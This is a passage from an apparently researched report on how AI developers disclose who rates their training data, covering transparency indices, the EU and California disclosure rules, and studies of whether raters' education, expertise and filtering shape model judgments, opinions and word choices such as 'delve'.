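A company could fully satisfy all three indicators without disclosing its raters' education, field, nationality, languages or family background. It would also not have to describe its entry tests unless they appeared in its instructions.

The 25% rule can also leave out countries that supply much of a pool. At most four countries can reach the threshold, and none would in a pool with 24% of its workers in each of four countries and 4% in a fifth. Among the 18 InstructGPT raters who stated a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, so a company that applied the same rule to nationality would have named no country. In the pool that judged moral dilemmas, it would have named Britain, with 34%, and omitted the United States, with 24.6%.

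Ranking sources by volume leaves another gap in disclosure. A vendor whose physicians wrote 2,000 rubrics could easily fall outside a company's five largest sources if crowdworkers supplied millions of quick comparisons. Graders reuse rubrics often, so the company might not have to mention the people whose individual judgments have the most influence.

#### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The first two editions of the Index had a separate group of seven indicators on data labour. A company could earn one point for disclosing who employed its workers and others for their location, wages, instructions and protections. In 2025 Wan and colleagues moved this group into a broader one on data acquisition and merged pay, location and protections into a single point. The change raised the standard, but partial disclosure of these three items no longer earns credit. A company that disclosed its raters'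 countries but not their wages would have earned a point in 2024 and would earn none now. None of the three editions had an indicator for raters' education or social class.

In 2024 many companies disclosed new information about human labour, but several of them said they did not use it, as IBM did in 2025. A rising score for data labour could therefore reflect fewer raters rather than better descriptions of them.

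Companies' average total score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Part of this fall may come from harder indicators, and part from a different set of companies. But the share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% of those approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, the only two Chinese companies in the Index, scored 32 and 26 overall, but those totals do not show how either did on human-generated data. Both release models for anyone to download, so a company can release a finished model openly and still disclose little about how it made it.

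Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, particularly in disclosing how they build their models, which their customers ask about. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reward for a high one, which would explain why Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle.

### The European training summary

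Disclosure to the Index is voluntary, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains how the duty works. It took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could only begin to enforce it a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect.

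Providers must use the AI Office's six-page template, which divides data sources into six categories: public datasets, private datasets from other companies, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data, and other sources. There is no separate category for data that people write or label to order. A company that runs a web crawler must give the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the period of collection, and the kinds of sites it visited. For other sources, the template has a yes-or-no box, a space for a description and a space for optional comments.

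OpenAI used that space in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated a day before the model's European release in September 2026. OpenAI wrote that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks, and gave the example of working with "experienced professionals" on data that represents real knowledge work. The two-sentence passage does not state how many professionals there were, their occupations, where they lived or how much experience they needed.

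Those two sentences still have some value as evidence, because the developer of a leading model confirms in a legally required document that professionals made some of its training data. OpenAI published the minimum and average experience of its experts for GDPval, which is only a test, and could presumably have done the same for these professionals.

Google and SpacexAI (formerly xAI) disclosed no more about their raters than OpenAI did. Google's summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and SpacexAI's is *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

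| Model | Date of summary | People who made data | What the summary adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | OpenAI, its vendors, "experienced professionals" | Data that represents knowledge work |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Employees, "tutors", contractors, third parties | Employees and tutors create data where suitable data is not available |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | 2 July 2026 | Google's "workforce" | Training included human-preference data |

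None of the three states the number of raters or names a vendor, a country, a language that raters spoke, a degree or a test. They are vague about languages in general. OpenAI and SpacexAI describe the languages of their training data in the same sentence, which begins "Multilingual, with strong English coverage". That sentence is probably boilerplate, since two rival companies are unlikely to have arrived at identical wording by examining their own data.

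The template's categories can also hide human work. SpacexAI reports under synthetic data that its tutors used the company's own models to produce text and audio conversations. Tutors who steer these conversations choose topic, tone and language much as raters do, but a count of human contributions to Grok based on the other headings would omit them. Google's private datasets cover scientific reasoning, mathematics and educational materials. Google may have commissioned some of this material from experts or bought it from publishers, and its summary is consistent with either.

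The law's purpose explains much of this. Legislators wanted to help people with a legitimate interest, such as authors whose books a company had copied, exercise their rights. Such an author has far more need to know which websites a crawler visited than who graded the model's answers.

Campaigners pressed for a strong requirement on training content. Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* describes how the European think tank and the Mozilla Foundation drafted a blueprint for the AI Office's template and updated it in September 2024 after more feedback from experts. The final template has no question about annotators. If developers had to state how they recruit annotators, they would have to disclose rules such as "a medical licence and fluent English". Outsiders could then roughly estimate the makeup of the pool, but they would still not know who had applied or passed.

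#### How well companies comply

Blankvoort and colleagues also devised a way to grade the summaries, using six qualities from earlier research on technical documents. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness show how informative a summary is, while accessibility and comprehension show whether readers can use it. The researchers turned these qualities into 242 specific metrics, of which 46 deal with crawled data and 28 with synthetic data and other sources combined. Because the framework follows the template section by section, a high grade would mostly mean that a company had answered the template's questions well, and a company could get one while saying little about raters.

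An exhaustive search found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. GPT-5 had been on the European market since August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized Google and Mistral because their new models also lacked any meaningful summary in December 2025.

The threat of enforcement seems to have helped. By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had assessed 39 summaries but could not find another 20 that it considered mandatory (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Even the published ones took a lot of manual searching to find. OpenAI, for instance, kept its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, although the law requires companies to provide it in the same context as the model.

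AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models with missing summaries, along with models from IBM and Writer, which had the two highest totals in the 2025 Index. Some of these summaries may exist but not have been found. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, written by supporters of the assessment, acknowledges that the template has significant shortcomings but still calls it the best available chance to see what goes into the leading models.

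### California's law

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and adds little about raters. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the datasets were bought or licensed, and when the data was collected. If a dataset contains labels, the developer must describe the types of label but not the people who applied them. A company might name a data vendor when it lists its sources, but a phrase such as "third-party providers" may be enough for a high-level summary.

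Meta's public account of its training data follows much the same questions. In answer to one about types of label, Meta states that most of the data has no labels, and that any labels might show such things as sentiment, topic, safety or "human ratings". It does not mention the people who gave the ratings.

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic cites another California transparency law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which is about how developers manage catastrophic risks, not who labels their data.

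### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Anthropic says it withholds details of its human-generated data because they are proprietary and publishing them would harm its competitive advantage and intellectual property. This is convincing for some details. If a developer revealed that it had just hired 500 geophysicists through a particular vendor, its rivals could guess what it was working on and try to recruit the same people.

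A rival, however, would gain almost nothing from yearly summary figures showing, for example, that 40% of a developer's raters had a master's degree or that 30% lived in India. Vendors already reveal more in their advertisements, as when Mercor's notice for geophysicists mentioned a mineral exploration client. Open Future (2024) similarly argues that, for training data in general, trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse where there are legitimate reasons to publish.

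Some companies have found openness profitable. Heiko Ludwig, a researcher at IBM, says the company pitches to customers by offering to show them how its models are made. But IBM's customers are businesses with reasons to ask, and the same approach might do little for a company that sells chatbot subscriptions to the public. CIO Dive reported that some developers told the Index's researchers in 2024 that they were much more open with their customers than they could be in public. If that openness extends to raters, a hospital that buys a model may be able to find out whose physicians trained it, though a patient cannot.

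Google cites security as its reason, arguing that detailed information about training data helps attackers reconstruct or manipulate it. The strength of this argument also depends on which details are disclosed. Someone trying to corrupt a model's training could use the vendor's name and a copy of the grading instructions to apply for the job and grade answers dishonestly. The suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network suggest that this risk is more than theoretical. But a table of raters' degrees would not help an impostor, who can already read the entry requirements in the job notice.

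Contracts also limit disclosure. IBM told the Index that it could not reveal how it pays Webhose, one of its data suppliers, because their agreement forbids it. Raters sign confidentiality agreements too, so they cannot provide the missing information themselves. But developers are large customers who can negotiate the terms of new contracts. Anthropic already requires its platforms to follow wellness standards, and it could add a clause that requires an annual count of raters by country and qualification.

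Such a clause would also address the problem that vendors hold most of the information, not developers. Writer's ignorance of its suppliers' practices is probably genuine, and a company that buys finished datasets may know even less. Vendors could compile the totals from their existing files without giving developers any names. The exception is parents' education, which vendors have no reason to have asked about, so someone would have to run a survey.

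Privacy is a more serious concern than the companies' own answers suggest. HealthBench's 262 physicians span 60 countries and 26 specialties. A table of country by specialty would have 1,560 cells, about six for each physician, and a colleague could probably recognise the only dermatologist from a small country. The usual remedy is to publish broader groups. Six world regions and five specialty groups would make 30 cells, averaging about nine physicians each, and the publisher could merge any that were still too small. It could also publish only once a year, because comparing one monthly table with the next might reveal a new rater's details.

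In 2018, well before expert raters became a large business, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, short descriptions to accompany any language dataset. According to a *DataBrief* on AI training by the Virginia General Assembly, these cover, among other things, why the makers chose the material, which variety of a language it contains, and the annotators' demographics. In the original proposal, those demographics include age, gender, ethnicity, native language, relevant training and socioeconomic status. The Index, the European template and California's law all omit socioeconomic status.

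Bender and Friedman designed data statements for single datasets, but a frontier model may draw on hundreds, from many vendors. A developer could instead publish one statement covering all the human judgments it bought in a year. Shares of paid hours would be harder to manipulate than headcounts. A company could advertise raters from 80 countries by signing up one person in each, but those recruits would barely change a table of hours. An anonymous survey like the one OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters would be a workable way to ask about family background, provided that the developer also published the response rate.

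## Whether screened and highly educated raters judge differently

Figures on raters' backgrounds matter only if people with different backgrounds judge answers differently. Several teams have tested this by giving many people the same texts or models and comparing their judgments. Most of these teams studied ordinary crowdworkers, so applying their findings to physicians at Mercor takes some guesswork. The professional translators and AI safety researchers in other studies are more like expert raters, but they were helping to build evaluations, not training models.

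### Education in four rating tasks

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 Americans through Prolific, in samples that matched the country's mix of sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 responses to four tasks. Some participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and others answered questions about short passages, rewrote work emails to be more polite or rated the emails' politeness. For three of the tasks, Pei and Jurgens estimated the effect of education while holding gender, age and race constant.

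| Task | Raters | Graduate degree, compared with high school | Largest difference by age, compared with 18 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, rated 1 to 5 | 262 | 0.05 higher, not statistically significant | 0.31 higher at 60 to 64 |
| Reading comprehension, scored 0 to 1 | 459 | 0.06 higher | 0.12 higher at 50 to 54 |
| Politeness, rated 1 to 5 | 506 | 0.14 lower | 0.31 higher at 50 to 54 |
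| Rewriting emails | 257 | Not compared | Not compared |

Age and race mattered more than education in all three comparisons. Black raters, for instance, scored the same comments 0.18 higher for offensiveness than Asian raters did, and the same emails 0.19 higher for politeness. Men and women did not differ significantly on offensiveness.

Education affects politeness ratings, but only modestly. Rewriting the emails to be more polite raised their average score by 0.8 points, from 2.8 to 3.6. The gap between raters with graduate degrees and those who stopped at high school was about a sixth of that. Raters with only a college degree gave almost the same scores as those with graduate degrees, so a vendor that required a master's instead of a bachelor's would have barely changed the ratings on this task.

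Whether such a gap affects a model depends on how the developer collects judgments. A physician who marks every reply 0.14 points lower than another rater does still prefers the same reply in each pair, so her severity doesn't change the results of preference comparisons. It would change the results if she scored replies one at a time.

The statistical tests overstate how certain these results are. Each rater in the politeness task judged 50 emails, and the regression adjusts for differences between emails but not for raters who are habitually generous or harsh. If such habits caused a tenth of the remaining variation in scores, the margin of error for education would be about 2.4 times as wide as the published one (√(1 + 49 × 0.1)). The politeness result would still be statistically significant after that correction, but some weaker results might not be.

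Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with the scores earlier annotators had given the same comments. White raters' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the earlier scores, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original annotators were probably mostly White. Much of this gap could come from sample size. Each comment received about nine ratings, perhaps six from White raters and one or two from Black raters. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than an average of one or two, so it would correlate more strongly with almost any reasonable measure of offensiveness.

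### What people with graduate degrees want from a model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to describe how an AI should behave and then talk to some of 21 models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the 1,500 descriptions and recorded which values each person had asked for. Truthfulness was the most common, with 49% asking for it, and less than a quarter asked for any other single value.

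People with a graduate or professional degree were 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, 12 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty, and 7 points more likely to ask for a range of viewpoints. But they were 11 points less likely to ask for politeness and 9 points less likely to ask for friendliness. A model trained on their preferences might give the parent of a feverish child a more careful but less comforting reply.

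Because of these differences, screening could noticeably change the share of raters who ask for politeness. Suppose 15% of an unscreened pool had graduate degrees, and 13% of that group asked for politeness, compared with about 24% of the other raters. The overall share would then be about 22%, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observed. Admitting only people with graduate degrees would lower it to 13%.

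That projection relies on fragile estimates. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call their regressions exploratory, and they used the same answers to choose which traits to include and to estimate the traits' effects, which tends to exaggerate those effects. Coding the answers was also partly subjective. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

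The qualities people ask for may also differ from those they choose. Kirk and colleagues asked participants which qualities mattered to them, and later why they had preferred particular replies, but the two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Someone with a doctorate who doesn't ask for politeness might still pick the politer reply.

### Countries, groups and individuals

Kirk and colleagues had participants rate the models' replies and ranked the models by how often each beat the others. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than in the whole pool. Meta's Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and the French model Mistral-7B rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole pool, the top ten models were nearly tied,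 so a small regional sample could easily reorder them.

The models' ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well when participants raised controversial subjects and badly when they could talk about anything, while the reverse was true of Claude 2. A developer comparing raters in two countries would have to give both groups the same questions, or it might think they liked different responses when they had only asked about different things.

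Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. A model chosen by 100 American men generally suited the American population less well than one chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans. When 100 White Americans chose, the population as a whole was better off than under the representative group's choice, but non-White people were worse off, which a check of average satisfaction would have missed.

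When the most popular model appeared beside three others, American participants ranked it first 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half the time. In one cluster of conversations, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked near-identical questions about whether God exists, yet individuals differed in which replies they liked.

These individual differences are much larger than the differences by education. Suppose that 59% of people with graduate degrees ask for truthfulness and 48% of other people do, which is roughly the gap that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found. Two people without graduate degrees would then differ on whether to ask for it 49.9% of the time, and someone with a graduate degree and someone without one would differ 50.4% of the time, so knowing whether a rater has a graduate degree barely helps predict what that rater wants.

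A reward model, however, learns from many raters at once, so individual quirks largely cancel out while a shared tendency remains. An 11-point tendency would reverse the majority only on fairly close questions. For example, it could raise support for a reply from 45% to 56%, but 20% support would rise only to 31%.

### Traits that come with a degree

People with degrees usually differ from other people in more than education, and researchers have separated only some of these differences from the effect of education itself. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could account for age, gender, region and familiarity with AI, but not for politics. If people with graduate degrees in the sample leaned towards one party, politics could explain part of the apparent effect of education.

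Education can also overlap with other traits in unexpected ways. Among the raters for *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgments about harm from AI, those with more education tended to have higher incomes and to consider religion more important. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.20), and the published significance levels imply only about 100 raters. Highly educated people elsewhere may well be less religious, so selecting for education could make one vendor's pool more religious and another's less.

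Vendors rarely measure some of the traits that affect accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes annotators who checked AI-suggested labels, a task with definite right answers. Fewer than half of them answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Among those who did, annotators who liked AI more left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and the half who liked it less were more accurate overall. Bonuses for top performers made no meaningful difference.

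This could matter for expert raters, who mostly correct AI output. Mercor's notice for bilingual specialists requires familiarity with ChatGPT or similar tools. Regular users may know the tools' typical mistakes better, but they may also trust them more. Nobody appears to have checked which effect is stronger among people who apply for this work.

### Filters that remove raters who disagree

Developers and vendors also remove raters after the work has started, often because their answers differ too much from other raters' answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filters separate spammers, who answer without proper effort, from honest raters with unusual views. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable.

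In the first, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and earlier researchers had used several kinds of evidence to identify 19 of the raters as spammers. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of the work, and 40 counted as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues applied three standard filters that score raters from their answers alone. One scores raters by their average agreement with each of the others. Another, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates the probability that a rater is answering properly rather than following a habit of their own.

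Most raters are honest, so removing nobody classifies 85% of them correctly in the first dataset and 81% in the second. A filter improves on that only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. None of the three filters ever did so on the Mechanical Turk survey. On the safety conversations, MACE and the simple agreement score helped when they removed fewer than about 10% of raters, and worked best when they removed 2 to 4%, or two to five people.

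As they removed more raters, all three filters eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters, and they generally made the remaining answers more uniform. CrowdTruth narrowed the range of opinion fastest. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters with such filters.

The filters failed partly because they rely on the false assumption that spammers click at random. Most real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If most raters consider most conversations safe, someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading will agree with the majority quite often. A careful rater who sees danger in a third of the conversations will agree less, so an agreement filter would remove the careful rater first.

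Entry tests like Meta's reward agreement with the researchers, so they carry a related risk. The 5% limit does not apply to them directly, because a test can include items that identify people who don't read, and many candidates fail for good reasons.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest using questions with unambiguous answers, together with records such as the time each rater spends. Such questions are fairer to people with unusual opinions, but only if the answer key is right. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 imperfectly scored answers in their reading task and found eight where the crowdworkers were right and the official answer was wrong. A vendor that used those eight as calibration questions would have penalised people for correct answers.

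A small minority's opinions can also be missed when no raters are filtered out. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes simulations in which a statistical model required more raters per item to recover the opinions of a smaller minority. If a group makes up 10% of a pool and each item goes to three random raters, 73% of items reach nobody from that group. With 15 raters per item, 21% still do not reach anyone from the group. Removing even a few members of such a group for disagreeing would make its views even harder to detect.

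Screening does not have to reduce diversity. *Study debunks myth of job testing as race barrier* (2008), a press summary of research by the economist David Autor, reports that job tests could raise productivity without reducing minority hiring, even though minorities tend to score lower on standardised tests. This could happen if managers' informal judgments already excluded as many minority applicants as the test did. So the effect of a rater test also depends on what it replaces. A short written exercise might admit a more varied group than a preference for graduates of famous universities.

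### Professional translators and untrained assessors

The argument for experts is strongest where a layperson cannot notice a mistake. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two conversations, the participant had chosen the reply with the most errors. Another participant, who knew Italian comics well, questioned a model until it made something up, and noticed the fabrication. On GPQA, the science test, people with PhD-level training in the subject answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as skilled people from outside the field.

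Translation allows a closer comparison, because the professional translators and the assessors in *Beyond Prompts* used the same detailed marking scheme. The assessors were also native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they needed no professional experience or translation degree. They worked on 300 English passages, each with two Russian translations chosen to be hard to tell apart. Three translators independently marked the errors in every translation. The marks from two of them served as the standard, and the researchers measured how closely the marks from the third translator and the assessors matched it.

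| Group | Chose the same translation as better | Match on location of errors (F1) | Serious errors found | Cost of 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 75.3% | 45.5 | 65.3% | $48,920 |
| Assessors who saw both translations | 68.0% | 42.8 | 55.7% | $6,500 |
| Assessors who saw one at a time | 65.0% | 37.7 | 49.8% | $6,865 |

F1 combines the share of the standard's errors that a person found with the share of that person's marks that matched the standard, with 100 as a perfect score. The assessors' marks matched the standard about as often as the translators' did, but the assessors missed more errors. Showing the assessors both translations closed about two-thirds of the gap in F1, so changing the screen layout affected F1 more than the remaining difference in credentials did.

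The translators also took longer, with a median of 14 minutes per translation against five for the assessors, and the extra time may explain part of their advantage. With 300 pairs, each percentage for choosing the better translation has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the three-point difference between the two groups of assessors could be due to chance.

A developer might do nearly as well with several assessors as with one translator. If one translation in each pair really is better and everyone's mistakes are independent, two translators who agree 75.3% of the time must each be right about 86% of the time. Under the same assumptions, an assessor who sees both translations is right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three such assessors would be right about 85% of the time, at roughly 40% of a translator's cost. The assessors' mistakes probably overlap, because none of them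 was required to have training in translation, so the vote would help less than these figures suggest.

The comparison's design also favours the translators, because other translators set the standard. If professional training gives people a shared taste for certain phrasing, an assessor who judges language well but has different taste would lose marks. *Beyond Prompts* did not use a panel of ordinary Russian readers, who might have ranked the fluency of some pairs differently.

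Seeing a model's judgments can change experts' own. In a separate test on 600 translations, translators marked errors independently, then revised their markings after reading an AI-generated report. The average number of errors marked rose from 5.6 to 7.0 per translation, and their accuracy scores fell. Some of that increase may come from taking a second look, since the test had no group that revised without the report. Another group, which had the report from the start, marked an average of only 6.0.

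### Experts who disagree with one another

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge model-written proposals for new research. This task is more open-ended than judging translations, whereas translators share a professional idea of what counts as an error. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience and came from two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5.

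The researchers' scores implied which proposals they preferred among those written for the same question. At first, any two researchers agreed on the better proposal 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. If a developer had hired one of them to grade proposals, the grades would have depended largely on which researcher it hired.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each revised judgment with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The discussion may have corrected some misreadings, but agreement across all 353 comparisons was 49%, slightly lower than before. Agreement was 68% in the 65 comparisons where the judge reported strong confidence.

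For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. They estimate agreement on these 92 pairs at 77%, similar to the translators' 75%. A published agreement rate for experts can therefore depend heavily on which items the researchers discarded, and the rate on the unfiltered set may be far lower.

The low agreement rates in *TASTE* weaken the idea that similar credentials produce a single expert view, especially because the ten researchers worked in the same small field. Their opinions could still be useful, since one might spot a flaw in the method that another missed, and two good scientists can reasonably disagree about which problem matters more. *TASTE* had no group of non-experts, so it doesn't show whether experience improves judgments of research.

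### How the kind of task changes the case for screening

When a question has one correct answer, a test of relevant knowledge is the best-supported screen. A degree is a much weaker screen for general skills. In POPQUORN, a graduate degree was associated with a reading comprehension score 0.06 points higher. Being in one's early fifties rather than a young adult was associated with twice that difference. A vendor that needs careful readers would do better to give every applicant a reading test, with an answer key that several people have checked.

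Items that require professional judgment need expert raters, preferably more than one per item, because two physicians with the same licence may disagree about how cautious the advice should be. Developers could have a second physician write a rubric independently and keep both sets of criteria where they conflict. This would double the cost of the rubric, but that cost may be spread over thousands of graded replies.

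None of these studies gives a reason to trust people with degrees more on contested values. Nearly all PRISM participants considered factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. For such tasks, there is good reason to screen out people who don't read the question, but little reason to screen people by their conclusions.

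Many jobs mix these kinds of task. A developer could ask a physician to judge a reply's safety and a broader group of parents to judge its tone, then combine the two judgments. That would draw on physicians' medical knowledge without making their taste the standard for everyone.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned applicants for rating work to different screens and compared the judgments of those who passed. A vendor could easily run one. It could randomly assign applicants to be screened by degree, by a knowledge test, or by an attention check alone, then pay those who passed the same rate to judge the same replies. If it also paid a random sample of the rejected applicants to do the same work, it could measure how many errors each screen prevented and which opinions it removed.

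## Whether the make-up of the pool shows in finished models

Who the raters are would hardly matter if training erased the differences between them. Researchers have looked for traces of raters in the opinions models express and in the words models overuse. A resemblance between a model and its raters is, alone, weak evidence of their influence, because a model that answers like a graduate may have learned to do so from raters with degrees or from the large amount of text that graduates have put online.

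### Opinions before and after human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center opinion polls of Americans. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer. Then they compared those probabilities with the answers of 60 groups, such as Catholics or people with incomes under $30,000.

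Their score takes into account how far apart two answers lie on the scale:

alignment = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

*N* is the number of options, and *W* (the Wasserstein distance) is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. For example, a group might split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that puts all its probability on "a great deal" is one step away on average and scores 0.67. A model that puts it all on "not at all" is two steps away and scores 0.33.

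Base models, which had only learned to predict text, answered most like people with lower incomes and less education, and like Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback answered more like liberal, well-off, well-educated and non-religious people, although two of them were still closer to conservatives on questions about religion. The table gives some of the scores.

| Group | OpenAI, base (davinci) | OpenAI, with feedback (text-davinci-003) | AI21, base (j1-grande) | AI21, with feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
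|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's later model, text-davinci-003, matched all four groups worse than the base model, davinci, did. The match fell by about 0.11 for poorer and very conservative people but only 0.06 or 0.07 for richer and very liberal people, which reversed the order of the groups. Much of the overall drop probably came from overconfidence, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people in any large group disagree. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci.

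Human feedback changed AI21's model much less. Santurkar and colleagues describe it as similar to the base models, though its scores shifted slightly towards liberals. So human feedback doesn't by itself give a model the opinions of rich graduates.

OpenAI's result fits the age and education of its known raters, since most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were young and had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues noticed the match but warned against inferring the make-up of the pool from it, because OpenAI's production data and workers were not public. Nationality fits less well, since it isn't obvious why a group with many Filipinos and Bangladeshis would move a model towards the views of non-religious Americans. Every model also represented people over 65 poorly, including the base models, which were trained without raters.

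### Newer models

Those models are obsolete, but later studies find a similar political lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on role-played political scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Röttger and colleagues had models write about debated issues and found them closer to Democrats than to Republicans. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than their base models.

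These results concern politics, and the recent evidence on education is more indirect. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained models to predict individual participants' political preferences, and every model was more accurate for people with a college education. This accuracy measures how well a model can imitate someone, not which opinions it gives by default. It may be higher for graduates because they hold more predictable combinations of views.

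### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known claim about raters' influence is that ChatGPT uses "delve" so often because its raters do. Hern (2024) proposed this in a Guardian column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. Hern argued that companies hire raters in Africa, and that Nigerian business English uses the word much more than British or American English does.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. It was one of 21 words that had spiked without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when writing abstracts.

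It is less clear whether the word is especially Nigerian. Juzek and Ward found that the 21 words were not particularly common in any of the national varieties of English they checked, though most of the samples contain only about a million words. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a larger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in Asian varieties, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This counts against Hern's claim but does not refute it, because news is not business English. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found the word four times as often in Nigerian text as in American text, but the Nigerian figure is based on only five occurrences.

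#### Do raters reward such words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the other half of the claim, that human feedback teaches models to overuse words. They had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the post-trained model's. They then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts, one with many of the words that post-training had made more common and one with few.

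Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Under the reward-model formula, that preference corresponds to a gap of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.10, between the two abstracts' scores. The standard form of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of reply by e^(0.10/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common choice, those odds rise by a factor of about 2.6, so a slight preference in the comparisons can become a noticeable tendency in the model.

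However, it would not explain an 84-fold rise in "nuanced", and participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. The experiment also did not directly test "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract that contained it or another of the most notorious words. The analysis excluded nearly half the participants because they failed the checks on attention, speed or completion.

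Most importantly, the experiment had no comparison group. If Americans also choose such abstracts 52.4% of the time, the raters' region doesn't explain the preference. Juzek and Ward suggest that the raters' youth could explain it, since most of the overused words were already spreading. They also suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. In their earlier, inconclusive experiment, 201 participants in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had come to associate the word with ChatGPT.

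#### Two versions of Llama

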